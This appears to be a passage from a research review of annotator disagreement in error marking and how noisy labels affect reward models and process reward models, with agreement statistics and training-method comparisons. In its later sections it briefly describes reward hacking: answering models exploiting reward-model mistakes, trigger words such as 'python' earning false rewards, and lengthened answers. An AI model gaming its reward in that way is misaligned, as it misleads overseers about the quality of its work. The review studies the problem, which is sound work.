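Each explanation predicts different results if researchers score the same marks more leniently, have the same people repeat the task, or ask annotators to judge each other's marks.

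| Test | Missed errors | Loose boundaries | Real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show one annotator another's marks | accepts them | accepts the error but may move its edges | rejects them |
| Ask the same person to start again later | finds different errors | marks the same errors with different edges | makes the same choices |
| Count any overlap instead of exact matches | little change | agreement rises sharply | little change |

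The most direct test is to ask annotators to accept or reject each other's marks. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a task where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

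Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three upheld 82.8%. So most of the original labels were acceptable to people who may have chosen a different one. But in 188 of the 500 sentence pairs, at least one label was supported only by explanations that their own writers no longer accepted. Real differences and mistakes were both common, even though Weber-Genzel and colleagues had chosen sentence pairs on which people were known to disagree.

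Removing the explanations that their own authors rejected raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and removing instead those that the other annotators rejected raised it to 0.69. Much of that rise is automatic, since deleting unpopular labels removes disagreement. The verdicts are more informative, because a label that its author withdraws was probably a slip, while one that the author keeps and the others reject reflects a real disagreement.

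The review experiment by Riley and colleagues can serve as a rough version of this test for translation errors. In the Apple study, about half of one translator's marks in WMT's 2023 data overlapped another's. If the same was true in the review experiment, about half of the marks in a colleague's annotation were ones the reviewer would not have made. Reviewers deleted only 21% to 25% of all the marks, so they kept at least about half of the ones they would not have made.

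By this estimate, missed errors and real differences are both substantial. Anchoring may have made reviewers too lenient. The same data should allow a better estimate. Every reviewer had already marked the text alone, so one could check what each reviewer did with only the marks they hadn't made themselves.

Having the same person annotate the same text twice shows how much disagreement arises without a second annotator. In the re-test by Kocmi and colleagues, the ESA annotators' scores correlated at 0.40 with their own from two months earlier and at 0.48 with another group's. When they had marked an error in a segment, they marked one there again 70% of the time, and a different group did so 67% of the time. Annotators with firm personal standards should have agreed with themselves much better than with others.

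Labels can be less stable than boundaries. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. Kappa between the attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The study had only one reader, who also invented the labels, and the task wasn't error marking. Still, disagreement of this size between two annotators would be weak evidence that they hold different views, since one person's repeated attempts can differ as much.

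Researchers can compare exact and lenient scores without collecting new annotations. *MisSpans* uses such a comparison to conclude that its annotators mostly found the same pieces of misinformation, even where their exact spans differed. The two scores must differ only in how they treat boundaries. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* reports a span-overlap F1 and a kappa over tokens, but the gap between them doesn't measure boundary disagreement, because the two scores also differ in how they count spans and correct for chance, and both come from only ten documents. F1 was 0.69 and kappa was 0.33 for passages that don't connect the works they cite, which looks like a case of loose boundaries. But F1 was 0.49 and kappa was 0.83 for badly formatted citations, which have much clearer edges.

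## What disagreement does to reward models

Reward models often learn from one person's marks on each text. If two annotators would have marked a text differently, the training data depends on which of them received it, and the data doesn't show that the other would have disagreed.

### From a mark to a reward

We can apply the overlap rule of Wu and colleagues to A and B's text. Suppose its 100 characters form two sentences, at 0–60 and 60–100. Both annotators marked part of the first sentence, so it gets the label "has error", and their disagreement over boundaries and severity doesn't change its label. Only A marked anything in the second sentence, so it gets "has error" from A's marks and "no error" from B's.

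The reward model estimates the probability q that a sentence contains an error. Training reduces a loss of −log q for a sentence labelled "has error" and −log(1 − q) for one labelled "no error". B labelled the second sentence "no error", so the loss on it is lowest when q is 0. B may have overlooked the error, but the loss is the same as if B had checked the sentence and approved it.

The reward model then scores each new sentence from the answering model as +1 or −1. Wu and colleagues multiplied these scores by 0.5 for factual errors and 0.3 for relevance errors. If the second sentence's error is factual, similar sentences could earn −0.5 after training on A's marks and +0.5 after training on B's. An unmarked error therefore trains the reward model to score faulty text as correct.

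More data doesn't fix this. Suppose a share p of annotators would mark a certain kind of error, and the training data contains many examples of it, each labelled by one person. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p. If 60% of annotators mark this kind of error, the model learns a q of 0.6, and the reward is −1. If only 40% mark it, the model learns a q of 0.4, and the reward is +1. Extra examples only bring q closer to 0.4.

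If missed errors alone explained the low agreement on translations, each annotator would miss at least half of the errors, and a typical error would earn a positive reward. But some errors are much easier to find than others, so a reward model would more likely penalize obvious errors and approve subtle ones.

Step labels can also conflict. If annotator A puts the first error at step 4 and annotator B puts it at step 5, A's label trains the model to classify step 4 as wrong, while B's trains it to classify that step as correct. The standard objective for labelled data, as set out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, excludes steps after the first error, so A's label gives the model no information about step 5.

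Wu and colleagues did separate "not checked" from "no error" in one case. They told workers not to look for factual errors in passages already marked as irrelevant, so they left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factual model's loss. But they also deleted relevance marks shorter than five words, because most of these carried little information or came from very strict workers. A sub-sentence whose only mark was deleted this way would have gone into training as "no error".

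### The case of QA-Feedback

Wu and colleagues released the QA-Feedback dataset in 2023. Fifteen workers, chosen through a qualification test, marked errors in answers from T5-large, a small model by today's standards. Two workers marked the same 300 answers. For 83% of sub-sentences, they agreed on whether there was a relevance error, and for 92% of sentences, they agreed on whether there was a factual error.

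Both figures are raw agreement. After the short marks were removed, the relevance data had 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without, so 48% contained an error. If both workers also marked 48% of sub-sentences in the agreement test, chance agreement was 0.50 and kappa was about 0.66.

The 92% agreement is harder to interpret, because kappa also depends on how common factual errors were. In the training data, 1,600 of 5,011 sentences (32%) had one, but this count leaves out sentences with only a relevance error. If the agreement test included those sentences, factual errors were rarer there. The table shows what 92% agreement would mean at different rates of factual error. The last column assumes that workers miss errors independently and never mark an error where there is none.

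| Sentences each worker marks | Chance agreement | Kappa | Errors each worker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.16 | 80% |

Agreement on 92% of sentences is therefore compatible with workers who find nearly every factual error and with workers who miss 40% of them.

The trained reward models matched the human labels on 69.6% of sub-sentences for relevance and 77.8% of sentences for facts. Wu and colleagues read 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all 20 concerned background information, which is hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant.

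These reward models were still useful despite their modest performance. Human judges rated answers from the language model trained with them better than answers from one trained with a reward model for overall preferences in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The reward model for overall preferences was only 57.2% accurate.

Training reduced factual errors but barely reduced relevance errors, on which workers agreed less. Wu and colleagues point to competition between the rewards, since an answer with fuller information also contains more background, though noisier labels could also be the reason. Without the relevance rewards, answers became about three-quarters longer, so those rewards did have some effect.

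### How high could a perfect model score?

If annotators make mistakes, even a perfect reward model will sometimes disagree with them. Suppose two annotators each give the wrong one of two labels at rate e, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 83% on relevance implies that e is about 9%, and agreement of 92% on facts implies that it is about 4%. A perfect model would then match one annotator's labels about 91% of the time for relevance and 96% for facts. The physicians of MedPRMBench agreed on 84.71% of steps, so for them e would be about 8%.

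Wu and colleagues' models scored 21 and 18 points below these limits, so mistakes in the test labels can't explain most of their errors. A model that is right with probability a matches a noisy label with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Solving for a gives a true accuracy of about 74% for relevance and 80% for facts, only a few points above the measured scores. Mistakes in the training labels may have done more harm, but this calculation doesn't measure their effect.

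The limit also depends on every item being equally difficult. Suppose instead that annotators are always right on 66% of items and guess on the other 34%. They still agree 83% of the time (0.66 + 0.17), but each is wrong on 17% of items, so a perfect model would score only 83% against their labels. If annotators are independent, are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every item, and agree 83% of the time, the limit is between 83% and 91%.

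Shared mistakes are worse, because they raise agreement. If both annotators overlook the same subtle errors, a model that also overlooks them will score higher than one that finds them.

There is some evidence that annotators' mistakes coincide. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had 18 annotators judge whether source documents supported each sentence of an answer. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and labels on which two annotators agreed were 89% accurate. If annotators made mistakes independently and at the same rate on every sentence, two who agreed would be right at least 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92% of the time. The lower observed accuracy suggests that some sentences misled both annotators.

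### Does disagreement average out?

One side of the dispute holds that a model can learn well from unreliable labels if it has enough of them, which is right when the mistakes are random. If a perfect annotator would label a sentence "has error" with probability p, annotators who flip labels at rate e will give it that label with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below one half, this probability is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so the best verdict doesn't change.

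Random label flips shrink every difference between sentences by a factor of 1 − 2e, so detecting the same difference takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. When half of the items contain errors, (1 − 2e)² is also the kappa between two such annotators. By this rule, a kappa of 0.66 requires about 1.5 times as many labels as perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0.4 requires 2.5 times as many. The extra labels are often affordable.

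Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, argue that this works only if the disagreement has no pattern. They simulated 3,000 items, each with a known correct label from a set of five, then created 200 corrupted versions of the labels with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

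When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas. It had not learned the mistakes, and some of its correct answers were marked wrong because the test labels were corrupted.

When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score on the corrupted test labels was then too high, because they contained the same bias. If the features were very good predictors of the correct label, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderately good predictors, it happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers commonly accept, and with weak predictors it could happen above 0.8.

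These results come from a small simulation with one input feature, but the argument applies to error marking. An annotator who misses errors is overusing the label "no error". If annotators mostly miss subtle errors, their mistakes also follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree. This test is useless with only two labels, because on every disputed item one annotator said "error" and the other said "no error". One can instead count how many of the disputed items each annotator marked as errors. If A marked 90 of 100 disputed sentences, A is stricter or more attentive than B, and the disagreement isn't random. One can also check whether disputed sentences are unusually long, come late in the answer or involve one type of error.

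Chen and colleagues found in real data that noisy test labels can make a detector look either less or more accurate than it is. They used a set of answers labelled for unsupported statements and replaced the test labels with noisy ones. When they flipped labels at random, the measured accuracy of a detector based on a language model fell from 0.738 to 0.656. When they used labels from another language-model judge, it rose to 0.930, presumably because the detector and the judge made similar mistakes.

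They also trained a detector on noisy labels and tested it on clean ones, with 15% noise of each kind.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |
| One or more dissenting annotators' labels | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting labels picked at random | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Labels from a language model | 0.643 | 0.701 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with the three realistic kinds of noise and didn't fall with random flips, as Reidsma and Carletta would predict. But F1 fell about equally with all four kinds, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of noise made no significant difference to training. The differences are small, so this experiment doesn't strongly support either side.

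A consistent bias can also be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on ratings of whole answers and found that shifting the ratings systematically had almost no effect on how well the model picked the better answer. The shift probably left most comparisons between answers unchanged. Random noise did more damage, although the model still performed well with 25% of the labels corrupted. Stricter annotators may likewise do little harm if they are equally strict with every answer, but their bias matters if it favours some kinds of text over others.

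### Noisy step labels

Most experiments on step labels use automatic labels. In a common method, a language model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step is labeled correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. This method makes systematic errors, because a capable model can recover from a wrong step, which is then labeled correct.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the effect of these mistakes by training three process reward models on the same 128,000 solutions. The first used the raw labels. For the second, they had a language model discard continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled. For the third, they also retrained the model several times, replacing any label that differed greatly from the model's score with that score.

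The table gives each model's F1 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench* and how often the solution it picked as the best of eight had the correct final answer.

| Training labels | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Recovered steps corrected | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Also relabelled by the model | 57.4 | 75.9 |
| No reward model, single answer | not applicable | 72.7 |
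| No reward model, majority vote | not applicable | 75.8 |

Choosing with the noisiest reward model was worse than not choosing at all. The middle correction changed the labels surprisingly little, raising their accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3% in a check against human labels on solutions from the same kind of model. F1 rose by 14 points because the correction removed one kind of systematic mistake, which supports Reidsma and Carletta's side of the dispute.

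Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, tested whether more noisy data helps. Their dataset has 565,000 solutions to problems with images. A model trained on a random quarter of it did only moderately worse than one trained on the full set. They also selected a tenth of the data, choosing solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps and whose steps labeled correct usually led to the right answer. A model trained on this tenth matched the one trained on the full set.

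Favouring mixed solutions changed the reliability of the labels, but it also gave the model many more examples of errors, since only 3.6% of steps in the full set were labelled "incorrect". In an earlier test, training on a quarter of the data with less reliable labels but 12.6% incorrect steps worked better than training on a random quarter. When errors are rare, adding examples of them can matter more than removing wrong labels.

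Human step labels are noisy too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. If these mistakes were random and independent, two labellers would agree on only 68% of steps.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, compared PRM800K with 50,000 steps they had labelled automatically with a stricter rule. Each reward model chose among 128 solutions from smaller language models. With Gemma2-2B, accuracy was 38.0% with the 50,000 labels and 35.8% with PRM800K. With Phi-3-mini, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 56.2%. With Gemma2-9B, PRM800K did better once more than 500,000 of its labels were used. Sun and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but their set also had equal numbers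 of correct and incorrect steps and used solutions from different models, either of which could explain some of the advantage.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained a model on PRM800K's solutions without any of the labels, using a language model's estimates of where the first error was. That model averaged 60.1% accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on the human labels. Choosing the best of eight solutions may require less of a model than finding the exact step that went wrong.

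### From noisy rewards to the trained model

An answering model produces whatever text earns a high reward, so it can find the reward model's mistakes and repeat them. Most research on this problem adds mistakes to an automatic checker of final answers rather than to human marks. Gupta and Joshi conclude from that research that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped.

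*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no threshold below which the noise was harmless. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the source of the noise. In *Noisy Data*, the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. Human annotators may produce similar labels if they miss the fluent, plausible errors that a good model makes most often.

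A reward model's worst mistakes are those the answering model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that wrongly rewarded answers because of the word "python" reduced arithmetic accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The paper concludes that a checker's overall error rate doesn't predict which outcome will occur. By the same reasoning, agreement between annotators can't predict it either. For example, if annotators skim the end of long answers, errors there will receive positive rewards, and the answering model can learn to write longer answers.

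Missed errors are probably also costlier than false marks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes a checker's quality as

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where a false positive is a reward for a wrong answer. If annotators' labels served directly as rewards, someone who finds 60% of errors and marks nothing false would have a J of 0.6, the same as someone who flips 20% of all labels at random. But Gupta and Joshi report that at an equal J of 0.3, a coding model in this study ended at 14.6% accuracy when most mistakes were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, against 20.8% with no mistakes.

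In most of the cases this report covers, annotators' labels are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the answering model. The reward model can smooth out random labeling mistakes, but it can also turn annotators' shared habits into rules that the answering model exploits. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a reward model trained on human labels collapsed within 50 iterations, while training against one built without human labels ran to the end with no sign of exploitation. Patterns in the human labels are one possible cause of the difference, but the actual cause is unknown.

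### Ways to train on disputed labels

Suppose a sentence contains a false claim, and only one of three annotators marks it. Each way of combining their labels gives the reward model a different target. The last column shows the reward the model would give similar sentences if it learned that target exactly.

| Method | Training target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | no error | +1 |
| Union | error | −1 |
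| Soft label | 1/3 error | +1 from a yes-or-no verdict; +0.33 from 1 − 2q |
| Model of each annotator | depends on the marker's record | varies |
| Drop the sentence | none | depends on similar sentences |

Giving rewards for coarser units, such as whole sentences, removes most disagreement over boundaries and requires only one annotator per text. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to reasoning in *STEPWISER*. Line breaks often separate an equation from the words that introduce it, so they taught a model to write its solutions in larger, self-contained chunks. Coarser units are less precise, because one wrong date brings a penalty for an otherwise correct sentence. Under Wu and colleagues' overlap rule, a mark that runs one character into the next sentence also labels that sentence as faulty. Coarser units also don't help when annotators miss errors.

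Taking the union of all annotators' marks finds more errors than a majority vote but keeps every false mark, so it suits tasks where annotators miss many errors but rarely make false marks.

Both methods triple the cost of each text. If mistakes are random, that money is better spent on new texts. When e is 9.4%, a majority of three is wrong about 2.5% of the time. By the earlier rule for random flips, 1,000 texts with majority labels are worth about 900 perfectly labelled ones, while 3,000 texts with one label each are worth nearly 2,000. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where mistakes distort the score directly. Chen and colleagues reduced the cost by starting with two annotators and adding more only when they disagreed, but this can't catch errors that the first two both missed.

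**Soft labels** keep the disagreement in the training data by recording the share of annotators who marked a sentence. They help only if the reward also uses the probability q, because a yes-or-no verdict turns 1/3 back into "no error". Even with q, the false claim in the table earns a small positive reward. Soft labels usually require several annotators per text, but *SCAN* (2025) creates them from automatic step labels by softening the labels of steps just before the marked error. In A and B's ten-step solution, a mark at step 5 would leave some doubt about step 4. The method assumes the true error is close to the marked one, and it weakens correct labels along with wrong ones.

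The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with everyone else's. Chen and colleagues used it to remove low-performing annotators. It requires many texts labelled by several people, and its standard form assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent. If most annotators miss subtle errors, the one who finds them will look unreliable.

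Researchers can also use estimated error rates to correct training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts the answering model's updates for the reward's false-positive and false-negative rates, which it estimates from a separate labelled set. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. But a related correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

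One can leave a disputed sentence out of the loss and still train on the rest of the answer, as Wu and colleagues did with sentences that workers hadn't checked for facts. This keeps more data than discarding the whole answer, as *ProcessBench* did with about 30% of its solutions. But two annotators have to label the same text to reveal which sentences are disputed, and errors that both miss stay in the data as "no error".

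Disputed items may also be the most useful ones. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the expected squared size of a training update from one step is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that an ideal model would call the step correct. This is largest for borderline steps. If a share η of labels is flipped at random, it becomes

(1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η

For a borderline step with q = 0.5, the expected squared difference between the label and q is 0.25 however many labels are flipped. For a clear step with q = 0.99, flipping 10% of labels raises it from about 0.01 to 0.11, and nearly all of the increase is noise. Mistakes on clear steps therefore disrupt training more than disagreement on hard ones, at least when the mistakes are random. Dropping every disputed item removes both the mistakes and the disagreement on hard steps.

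Disagreement can also make errors rarer in the training data, since annotators often agree more readily that text is sound than on where it goes wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that when 70.2% of step labels were "correct", their judge model could score well by labeling nearly every step correct. They discarded some of the correct steps to balance the two labels, and found this essential for stable training. However, a reward model trained on balanced labels overestimates how often errors occur, so its threshold may need adjusting before it is used on ordinary text.
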